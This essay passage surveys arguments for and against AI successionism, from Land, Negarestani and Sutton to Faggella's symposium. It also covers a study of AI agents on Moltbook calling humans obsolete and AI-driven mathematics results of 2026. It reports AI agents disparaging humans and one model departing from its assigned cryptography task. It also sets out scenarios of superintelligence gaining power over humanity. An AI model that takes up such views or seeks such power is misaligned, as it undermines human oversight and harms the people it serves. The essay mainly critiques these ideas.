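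Neural networks are better evidence, because language models have acquired a great deal of skill without anybody writing down the rules, though they learned from an enormous record of people talking to one another. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a clearer case, since it became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without learning from human games. It is hard to deny that AlphaZero has some kind of intelligence. But a subject of thought has to choose its questions as well as answer them, and AlphaZero does not evaluate whether a game is worth playing.

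In Triple Ampersand, Negarestani replies that "only time will tell" gives a reason for leaving the matter to time while implying that reasons are obsolete. Lê could answer that an argument can show where argument stops being useful. The more serious objection is that signals mean nothing without standards for interpreting them. Drilling settles the geologists' dispute because they agreed beforehand what would count as finding oil. If one kind of mind has outlasted all the others in two hundred years, somebody will still have to work out whether it understood more or just had more electricity.

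Negarestani also recalls Jack London's novel *The Sea-Wolf*, in which the captain Wolf Larsen lectures his victims on the survival of the strongest. Wolf's brother, called Death, can barely read and has no philosophy, but he is at least as good at surviving.

The result of a competition also depends on its rules. Negarestani borrows an example from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in which philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and wait for the one on their right, they will starve. They could all eat if the rules let only some of them reach for a fork at a time. They starve because the rules are bad, not because of anything about the philosophers. Anyone who wants competition to decide which minds should lead has to choose its rules first, and then give reasons for choosing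 them.

Lê's charge of humanism does weaken the claim in *Intelligence and Spirit* that any general intelligence needs language and company, which nobody has shown. But by 2025 Negarestani is also defending the more modest claim that power should remain intelligible enough for somebody to correct it. He says he doesn't ask future minds to obey our norms. A market, a blockchain or a silent superintelligence could be highly intelligent in its own way and still have no right to rule over those who can't question it. Lê's examples don't bear on that claim, because they concern what intelligence is rather than who may exercise authority over whom.

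### Answerable to whom?

An AI could answer to reasons without answering to humans. In *Intelligence and Spirit*, an AI revises its goals in discussion with other rational agents, who could all be AIs. If they argued too fast for people to follow, or in terms that no person could learn, they might still meet Negarestani's test even though humans could no longer take part. He could insist that people must be able to follow, but then the limits of human understanding would become limits on thought, as Lê says they already are in Negarestani's theory. If he doesn't insist, people will have to trust a debate they can't judge, which isn't very different from trusting the oracle. Roden's question to Davidson's followers, about who must be able to do the interpreting, is just as hard for Negarestani to answer.

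According to Lê, Negarestani also thinks there is no need to fear a malevolent AI, because a machine that can really reason will be open to having its ideals corrected. Human history casts doubt on this, since slave owners took part in the exchange of reasons all their lives and some wrote learned defences of slavery. Like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a mind can fully understand a criticism and not care. Negarestani comes close to admitting this in 2025, when he writes that a creature able to revise its ideas can produce better errors as easily as better truths. He therefore trusts institutions that expose claims to counterargument and replication, but these would have to work on a machine that might argue better than anyone in them.

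Whether present AI systems can make commitments at all is disputed. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, look for a position between inflated and deflationary accounts of language models, focusing particularly on whether the models are agents. Fluent sentences are not enough to settle this. *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude*, a French reply to Negarestani's 2025 essay, describes a novel whose author wrote a sentence, let a version of the early language model GPT-2 continue it, chose a continuation and carried on. By the end, the author could no longer tell which sentences were whose, but if a reader complained about a sentence, only the author could defend it or apologise.

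Today's models can produce a defence when someone challenges them, but it is less clear whether anything binds them to it in a new conversation with someone else. *A Darkness unto Itself*, a later essay in Triple Ampersand, keeps the standard set in *Intelligence and Spirit* but concedes that AI is probably not developing as the book imagined. In the book, K had to join a conversation before it could do much else, whereas contemporary systems are getting steadily better at acting on their own without acquiring the kind of reasoning that would keep their commitments consistent. If that continues, machines could do most of the world's research without ever meeting Negarestani's standard for a thinker.

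## AI successionism in the technology industry

Some people who build or fund AI hope it will replace humanity as the dominant intelligence. Others expect this to happen regardless and think people should welcome it. Both groups are successionists, and few of them ask whether the machines would meet Negarestani's standard for a thinker. Land argued that no mind can consistently rank anything above intelligence, but these successionists more often appeal to fairness to machines, the laws of physics and the pride parents take in their children.

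### Page and the charge of speciesism

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. Musk agreed that he was pro-human. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) quotes a report that the disagreement apparently ended their friendship. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page considered digital life the natural next step in cosmic evolution and expected things to go well if people let digital minds be free.

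The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that a pig's pain matters as much as an equal pain in a human, because species is no better a reason than skin colour for ignoring pain. By this reasoning, a machine that could suffer would have the same claim on us, even though it was made of chips instead of cells. That is a good reason not to mistreat conscious machines, but it doesn't justify letting them replace us.

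Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and have hopes and dreams, but Alexander bets that even Page would want humanity to fight them off. He adds that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. In his view, the rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which side is superior, and he would be most willing to accept AI as a replacement if it didn't use force.

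Page could agree, since he expected free digital minds to behave well. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery objects even to a peaceful replacement of humanity. She admits that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. But she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her own family, and she would not sterilise her relatives to make room for cleverer, kinder and happier people. She can accept very gradual change, like the evolution of apes into humans, if each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become intelligent and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

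Successionists can reply that biology also gives people an urge to hurt their enemies, which we rightly resist, and that favouring one's own kind has excused much cruelty. But people can favour their own without being cruel. A father may help his daughter with her homework without helping the girl next door, but he may not tear up the other girl's homework. Similarly, Panickssery's preference justifies refusing to make way for machines, but not mistreating machines that can suffer. The preference protects us less than it seems to, however, because machines could prefer their own kind too.

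### Verdon and the laws of physics

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) and posts online as Based Beff Jezos, appeals to what he sees as the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems instead of to fairness. Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that he calls e/acc a "meta-religion" about having faith in that drive. He has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that he doesn't care whether minds run on brains or chips. Alexander quotes a passage from an e/acc website that expresses no affinity even for "the human mind structure".

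Verdon also argues from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. He uses a rule that Gavin Crooks published in the late 1990s, which compares the likelihood of a change with that of its exact reverse. If a system gives off heat *Q* to surroundings at temperature *T*, the change is roughly *e*^(*Q*/*kT*) times as likely as its reverse, where *e* is about 2.718 and *k* is a tiny constant. This ratio grows so fast with *Q* that changes which give off much heat almost never reverse. For example, an egg that falls on the floor warms it very slightly, but nobody has seen that heat lift an egg back onto the table.

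The physicist Jeremy England used this rule to suggest that matter with a steady supply of energy may settle into forms that absorb it well, a process he called dissipative adaptation. Verdon applies the idea to life in general. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, quotes Verdon's conclusion that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. Verdon wants e/acc to help this process along.

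But the rule compares a change only with its own reverse, not with alternative outcomes. It explains why a broken egg stays broken, but it doesn't imply that a city is more likely than a desert. Using more energy doesn't require more intelligence either, since a forest fire gives off heat much faster than a library does. Even if physics did favour intelligence, Negarestani's reply to Land, that winning is not a justification, would still apply. Verdon himself calls his attitude faith, which describes it better than the equations do.

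The investor Marc Andreessen wants AI to develop just as fast but for the opposite reason. He wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that machines "work for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. He and Verdon could support the same laws and invest in the same companies for years, because their disagreement would make a practical difference only if machines became powerful enough to stop working for people. Richard Sutton rejects Andreessen's belief that this will never happen.

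### Sutton's four steps

Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to develop reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He set out his argument for succession in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025).

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
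2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that humanity will inevitably give way to AI, or to humans who have used AI to enhance themselves. Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument, and AI's progress since then has made the second and third look stronger, but the first and fourth are more doubtful. People can agree on a single restriction without agreeing about how to run the world. Governments that agreed on little else signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be much harder to restrict, because its owners stand to gain far more from it than anyone gained from those chemicals, but agreement is still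 possible.

The claim that greater intelligence brings power fits the history of humans and other animals better than the history of relations among humans. Sutton remarks in the same interview that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bomb. Most of the physicists who built it had no such influence either, though they were among the cleverest people alive. Sutton could fairly answer that the gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and a president would be much wider than the gap between a physicist and a president. But even a much more intelligent machine would gain power only if it sought power and people gave it the means to act.

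Alexander doubts that enhanced humans would last. People haven't merged with their swords, cars or laptops, he says, even though surgeons could implant a sword in someone's arm. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program working alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that by the time people can merge with AI, they will slow it down. People do merge with some devices, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, but these mostly repair the body and don't help anyone keep up with a machine.

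Sutton gives several reasons to welcome succession. Humans have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building one would be a great success. He thinks it would also begin the latest of four great stages in the universe's history, after stars, planets and life. He calls living things "replicators", which copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can make a child without knowing anything about neurons. Designers understand the machines they make, so they can improve them deliberately, and those machines can design others in turn.

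Today's AI doesn't fit this picture well. Engineers train a language model without designing its inner workings, which is why researchers had to investigate how Claude added two numbers. Sutton doesn't think highly of language models either. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience instead of from people. It aims to build a mind with a trillion adjustable parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. But the more such a mind learned for itself, the less its makers would understand it, so it might be more like their child than something they designed.

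Sutton is happy with that comparison. He says we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified because they aren't us. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them. He also compared Sutton to a Russian in the 1900s who was tired of the tsar and open to change, but should have asked what kind of revolution it would be. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor and that people shouldn't feel entitled to run everything because they were here first. This is a reason to consider alternatives, but it doesn't answer Patel's question of whether this particular one would be good.

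Parents also influence how their children turn out. Patel suggested giving AI good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, without planning its whole future. Sutton questioned whether there are any values that everyone can agree on, but said that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". Sutton's position is much gentler than Land's, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, because an inevitable succession would happen whether or not people agreed to it. If most people refused, Sutton would have to choose between the succession he welcomes and the consent he considers very important.

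### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective than Verdon or Sutton. He thinks humanity should hand over the future only to a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and valuable that we would be glad to let it decide what happens next. He says such a successor must be conscious and have autopoiesis. Biologists use that word for the way living things keep producing themselves, and Faggella uses it for a mind's power to keep developing new abilities and experiences. He discusses other criteria in a podcast series. The title of one episode, with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, which suggests that a successor need not be a machine.

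In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel attended on condition that, of the people she quoted, she named only the keynote speakers. She met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape the American government's AI policy. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine. The audience applauded loudly.

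Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed, saying he wanted AI to be a tool that allows humans to flourish. Faggella called him brave and told him he was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

The guests who went on to a hotel balcony for cocktails also disagreed with one another. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI, which would plan the merger and then control its own evolution and ours. He accepted that only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from a large AI company said he was fine with nobody surviving, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. But writing can outlast its author, as Jane Austen's novels have, and still be little consolation to the people who knew her.

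Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. She notes that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman once posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". She also connects the movement with investors who want to found private cities outside the control of democratic governments. These examples show that successionists have wealthy friends, but not how many people agree with them. The movement's influence is as hard to measure as Land's, since Altman's post reads like a joke and people go to symposiums for many reasons, as Carson did.

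Faggella's requirement of consciousness addresses part of the worry that the future could belong to unconscious minds. Alexander says it would be a loss, maybe a total one, if consciousness disappeared from the universe. With luck, consciousness comes with any kind of advanced information processing, and whatever outcompetes us will have it too, but it may come with only a few kinds. Alexander mentions Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*, in which the aliens are brilliant but not conscious. He adds that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI systems have nothing like them. This is weak evidence that those systems aren't conscious, because nobody knows whether brain waves produce consciousness or only accompany it.

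Nobody can yet apply Faggella's criterion, because there is no reliable test for consciousness in machines. Asking the machine would not help much, since it has learned from human writing how conscious beings describe themselves. If consciousness is as rare and precious as Faggella thinks, it is a terrible risk to replace humans, who are certainly conscious, with machines that may not be, and nobody would be left to notice a mistake.

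Alexander also wants successors to be distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model such as GPT can run at once, but together they might be more like a hive than a nation. He suspects that art comes partly from individuals trying to impress one another, in which case a single mind might never make any. Such a mind could still have both of Faggella's traits, consciousness and continued development, but it could not have a friend.

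In his interview with Patel, Sutton gave a practical reason to expect digital minds to stay separate. An AI could send out copies of itself, one to study Indonesia and another to master a new game, and then absorb what they had learned. But a copy might bring a virus or a hidden goal into the mind that absorbed it, and Sutton warned that you could "lose your mind this way". A cautious AI might therefore prefer to keep its copies separate and hear their reports, as people have to do with one another.

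Samuel rejects the cosmic viewpoint that Faggella and Sutton share. She writes that value is "always value to someone", and that humans are valuable to humans. This is a good reply to anyone who ranks species from the universe's point of view, because the universe has no preferences, and it keeps successionists from proving that AI matters more than humans. But a conscious machine would be valuable to itself too, so the reply doesn't prove that humans matter more than AI.

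Samuel doesn't want to keep humans exactly as they are, either. She discusses an encyclical in which Pope Leo calls on people "to remain profoundly human", which she interprets to mean that technology should cure diseases but not enhance the species. She finds this insufficient, since farming changed the shape of our jaws and algorithms are now changing our attention. She wants a new humanism for deciding which changes people should embrace and which they should refuse. This would allow much of what transhumanists want, but not the balcony researcher's plan, because that plan would leave no humans.

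### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but most of his essay is about why it might spread anyway. Many people who build AI know the argument that it could end in catastrophe. They also want to think of themselves as good, and people don't like holding beliefs that clash. Successionism removes the clash, because if AI is humanity's rightful heir, its builders are heroes on the winning side of history and the future will be good.

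Kulveit thinks culture produces ideas like successionism without anyone planning them. People recombine ideas they have already heard, and the combinations that make them feel better catch on. Successionism drew on familiar ideas. Environmentalists had taught people to feel guilty about what humans do to the planet, and the fights against racism and cruelty to animals had taught them to distrust anyone who limits moral concern to their own group. Calling AIs our children makes it sound natural for them to succeed us, and calling the change inevitable relieves people of having to resist it.

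A reader objected that somebody could write much the same essay about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain why people hold a view before answering their arguments for it. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom. The objection is a good one, because people who fear AI can also see themselves as heroes, and some earn a living from that fear. A comforting belief may be true, but Kulveit's account gives people a reason to check their arguments more carefully when the conclusion flatters them. It also implies that successionism should be most common among those closest to building advanced AI, but he offers no survey to show this.

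His direct arguments, in an appendix, are more useful. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as though the forms likely to happen soon would be good. He adds that humans could become much wiser than they are, both individually and together. If a much wiser humanity decided to hand over its future, that would be very different from losing it in a race between companies.

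### AI agents that call humans obsolete

Kulveit also expects AI systems to spread successionist ideas themselves, though mostly in mild forms such as talk of partnership or cosmic evolution. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, found some stronger forms on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts and reply to one another. Their data, exported in April 2026, contained about 1.08 million posts and 1.11 million comments by 103,408 agents.

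The researchers searched the posts for sentences that generalised about humans, such as "humans are" followed by a quality, and had GPT-5.1 classify 17,343 of them. It marked 5,248 as judgements about humans' competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality. About 73 per cent of these were negative, and most of the negative ones concerned competence. Agents described humans as slow, forgetful and unable to check work as fast as a machine. A slightly larger group of sentences described humans in other ways, such as having bodies or cultures, and was mostly neutral.

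Xu and colleagues also read a small set of posts they had found by searching for hostility to humans. In some of these, agents treated humans as an outdated standard of intelligence and looked forward to a future in which people had been "optimized out" or had lost their intellectual authority. The researchers do not say how many posts did this, and because they selected for hostility, they were bound to find some. They also tracked insults such as "meatbags". Of 36 posts that used such an insult and received comments, 11 had comments that repeated it, and five of the agents who repeated it had never used one before.

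Some of this is true, since people are slow compared with machines. The rest is hard to interpret. The 17,343 sentences came from fewer than 1.5 per cent of the agents' posts. Agents learn from human writing, which includes many stories about robots who despise people, and their owners can tell them what sort of character to play. An agent's claim that humans are obsolete is therefore not evidence that they are. But other agents, and people, can pick up the idea from these posts whether or not any agent believes it.

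### The same forecast, opposite hopes

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) concludes that people who argue about AI risk mostly disagree about what will happen. The study used language models to analyse what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. A DeepSeek model and a Claude model each broke every guest's reasoning into conclusions and premises, and GPT-4.1 combined the results. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Two doctoral students checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

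The guests reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence. The researchers compared optimists with pessimists in 9,182 pairs, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of them. When the researchers looked for the root of each disagreement, on average 40 per cent of the roots were about causes, 26 per cent were forecasts and only 11 per cent were about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether people can keep advanced AI under control, but both consider human extinction unacceptable.

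Successionists don't all share that starting point, and the study catalogues arguments that do without it. Four optimists reasoned that human bodies are fragile while machines can hibernate and repair themselves, so machines could carry life from Earth into space even if humans died out. Two pessimists started from the same comparison and concluded, unhappily, that the long-term future belongs to machines. The two groups make nearly identical forecasts but disagree about whether anything worthwhile would survive.

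Hardly any guests went as far as Faggella's audience. One argued that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because an AI would probably kill us for some higher purpose and interesting things could go on happening in the universe. Koçak and colleagues didn't separately measure the role of values in arguments about succession, and podcast guests are not a representative sample. Speakers also leave many of their values unstated, so the models had to infer more than 40 per cent of the value judgements. Still, the examples suggest that better forecasts would settle less of the dispute over succession than of the wider dispute over AI risk, because people such as Sutton and Panickssery could agree on every forecast date and still want different outcomes.

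### Leaving the question open

Some people who don't want AI to replace humanity still refuse to rule it out. One defender of Faggella argued in 2026 that he is asking what kind of process should shape the future, without assuming the answer is a machine. On this view, people who ban the question will be badly prepared for others they can't avoid, such as what we would owe to AI systems that could suffer. Keeping humans in charge might cause those systems to suffer on an enormous scale, and human government might become a tyranny that nobody could end. The defender wants a long period of reflection in which people stay open to answers they haven't thought of yet.

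These are good reasons to keep talking, and Faggella's critics would be unwise to take offence at the question. But the same reasons count against acting on his answer soon. A long reflection needs people who are still alive and still have enough control to act on what they decide. Humanity can postpone a handover but may be unable to reverse one. So anyone who wants to leave the question open has to oppose every form of succession that would close it.

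A different defence begins with private choices. In fifty years, someone might know an AI that was wise, kind and good company, and decide to leave it everything instead of having children. If enough people did the same, humanity could dwindle without anyone using force, which would satisfy Alexander's condition and Sutton's wish for voluntary change. Alexander's own optimistic story allows for something similar, in which humans perhaps die out because they prefer robots to real relationships. It would be hard to object to any one of these choices, but people could still object to their combined effect, as they object to traffic jams even when each driver has a good reason to drive. They would also want to know whether the AI was good company because it was kind or because its developer had trained it to be someone's heir.

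## Can humans follow where AI leads? Mathematics in 2026

The four-step argument for replacing humanity starts from the claim that human minds have limits that a machine would not have. When Land wrote "Circuitries", nobody could test this, because no machine had made an important discovery that people had long tried and failed to make. In 2026 AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved dozens of other famous problems in mathematics and computer science. We can now look at whether people managed to follow the machines' work.

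### Algebra and the dog

A dog can learn its name but can't learn algebra, because it can't form the concepts. The British philosopher Colin McGinn thinks humans are in the same position with some truths. In his 1989 essay "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?", he calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We find experiences only by looking inward and neurons only by examining brains, and McGinn thinks nothing we could infer from either source would connect the two. He doesn't consider the connection magical, and he allows that a differently built mind might understand it.

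McGinn's limit suits the four-step argument better than the Kantian limit Land started from, because it depends on how our brains are built and a machine might not share it. But the general evidence for it is mostly that humans are evolved animals and other animals have limits. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that those animals don't understand the questions either. A dog can't wonder about algebra, whereas we understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it. McGinn could rightly reply that a child may ask why the sky is blue without being able to follow the physics, but the child can often follow it as an adult.

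The physicist David Deutsch denies that any explanation is beyond human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he starts from the fact that even a cheap computer can run any program a supercomputer can, given enough memory and time. He argues that people are "universal explainers" in a similar way, so a superior machine could only be faster or remember more. People can make up for both with notebooks, computers and patience.

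But carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. Someone could work through a chess program's calculations by hand and play a brilliant move without seeing why it was good. Deutsch would answer that understanding is also a kind of computation, so the person could in principle carry that out too. That answer assumes unlimited time, however, and no one lives long enough to learn an explanation that takes ten thousand years.

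Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick rely more on what people already do with tools than on what they could do with unlimited time. In "The End of Science?" (2020), written with the physicist Taner Edis, they argue that the limits of an unaided mind don't apply to a mind with instruments. Nobody can see X-rays or multiply twenty-digit numbers at a glance, but people with detectors and calculators deal with both every day. They also distinguish between being unable to represent something and finding it unintuitive. Physicists can't picture curved four-dimensional space-time, but their equations represent it well enough to keep satellite navigation accurate. On this view, McGinn may have shown only that a correct theory of consciousness would feel unsatisfying.

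This is a strong reply to anyone who argues from the limits of the unaided brain, though it leaves open how much an instrument can do before the achievement stops being ours. An astronomer with a telescope still makes the observations, but someone who gets a proof from an AI may not have understood any of it.

### Following a proof and understanding it

If you add up the odd numbers in order, the totals are always squares: 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Algebra proves this, because adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². A student can follow every line of that proof and still wonder why it works. If she arranges *n*² dots in a square and adds a border along two adjacent sides, she will see that the border always needs 2*n* + 1 dots. She can then work out how many to add to a cube to make the next one. People who understand a proof can usually shorten it, adapt it to a new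 problem, or explain where it would fail.

In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls a computation epistemically opaque to people who don't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right. A modern weather forecast is opaque to every forecaster, because nobody could read through the arithmetic in a lifetime. In a 2009 paper, Humphreys distinguishes the science that people and computers now do together from a possible future science that computers do alone. As long as people take part, somebody has to put the results into a form that suits human minds, which computers working alone would not need to do. Humphreys concludes that human abilities no longer set the standard for scientific knowledge, which could therefore grow without any human learning anything.

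Mathematicians lived with some opacity before AI. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors, and few people, if any, have read it all. But somebody understood each part when they wrote it, whereas an AI's proof may contain parts that no person has ever understood.

### Six months of results

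*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often mathematics papers mention them. Of the top hundred, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which can settle a question without explaining much, made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This is evidence against the suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. The ranking measures fame rather than difficulty, but a lot of able people have usually tried and failed to solve a famous problem.

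The largest batch came from OpenAI on 6 October. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company gave its agents 4,000 problems and reported solving at least 372, or about one in eleven, with each solution taking about three hours of computing on average. It did not reveal which problems the agents failed to solve. The instructions were mostly simple. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open".

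The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. Below a trillion there are 37,607,912,018, and the formula is off by only 38,263. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann connected these errors with the places where the zeta function equals zero. He guessed that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. If they do, the errors stay small however far one counts, and below a trillion the formula can't be off by more than about 1.1 million. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he developed with the company's model Claude.

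In the 3SUM problem, a computer has to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes time proportional to *n*² for a list of *n* numbers, and many computer scientists thought no method could reduce the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced it to 1.9992, using an algorithm that Claude had discovered. The paper also reduced the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. With a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save about one per cent of the work, but the algorithm needs so much extra work not reflected in the exponent that it would be slower than the standard method. The result is valuable almost entirely because people can learn from it which problems are hard.

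A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect a network, such as a set of towns that need cables. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for finding one and proved that no other could be essentially faster, but they couldn't say how fast it was. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network and which, unlike earlier methods that fast, doesn't rely on chance. If the new algorithm works only by comparing costs, as Pettie and Ramachandran's does, then theirs must be essentially as fast.

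### Where the questions came from

People chose nearly all of these problems. Riemann posed his own, and students meet the spanning-tree problem in their first algorithms course. Companies then chose which famous problems to spend computer time on, and not only for mathematical reasons. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI tried its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

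The 3SUM result began when an Anthropic employee had an internal model investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. One task was to verify and improve some constructions whose security depends on a problem about networks being hard to solve. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, the model instead found a fast way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It wrote 16 million tokens (fragments of words) with no human input.

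This is less independent than it sounds, because part of checking a lock is trying to pick it. But a locksmith who is asked for a better lock and comes back with a way to open thousands of others has at least noticed that this matters more than the original job. The model's change of direction is some evidence that an AI can find its own questions, though it is only one case and the new question was close to the old one.

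The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some mathematicians have stopped ending their papers with open conjectures, so that bots can't collect them. These mathematicians probably think AI systems can't yet invent questions as good, since otherwise withholding their own would achieve little.

### Where the ideas came from

Khanna, Putterman and Song said that the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm were "entirely generated by AI". They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported their statement in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

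Alman and Vassilevska Williams's clear explanation of the idea behind the 3SUM algorithm shows how close people had come to it. Computer scientists already knew how to turn 3SUM into a problem of multiplying two tables of numbers and finding only some entries of the product. Fast methods from the early 1980s, by Arnold Schönhage and Don Coppersmith, compute the whole product by repeatedly splitting it into smaller multiplications, like a tree dividing into branches. Claude's algorithm follows a branch only if it contributes to one of the wanted entries. The difficult part is proving that the wanted entries share enough branches for this to save work.

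Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to skip unneeded work in this way, but they started from other multiplication formulas and failed. Schönhage's formula happens to have the right properties. The algorithm was therefore not beyond human minds in the way that algebra is beyond a dog's, since its parts had been in print for more than forty years and two people already had the right general idea.

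Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof describes a more mixed contribution. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from his note, in which he says he chose the direction. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a simple way to prove it. He built a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial can have only so many zeros, so this limited the number of points. The method is hard to apply to whole numbers because they have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

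Alpöge steered the work towards a setting where something similar might exist. Claude then suggested a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift taking the place of one repetition. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the whole collaboration took about six weeks.

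Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls that the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao had said solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing kinds. Tao also guessed, 35 days before the proof was announced, that a solution might not come until about 2050. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version used many ideas "that people had toyed with" but never put together. At first glance, he found the full proof completely different. If it contains a new kind of mathematics, it will be the best evidence so far that machines can have ideas people were not about to have.

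Even then, people might have had those ideas later. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished draft of another, after nearly twelve years' work without AI. Masullo's former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, considers it credible, though Masullo says it still has problems. If it succeeds, an unaided human will have reached the same result by another route, but its failure would not show that humans are unable to do so. The fact that nobody has solved a problem doesn't tell us whether it is beyond human ability or merely difficult, so no list of AI successes can prove that McGinn is right.

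The results do show that people are slow. An idea may be well within human ability and still go undiscovered for forty years, because there are too many combinations to try and too few people to try them. Someone who wants more discoveries has good reason to use machines, whether or not some truths are beyond human ability.

### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step in enough detail that a small program can check whether it follows from the previous ones. This proof has about 17 million lines. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to finish, and would probably not understand much of it.

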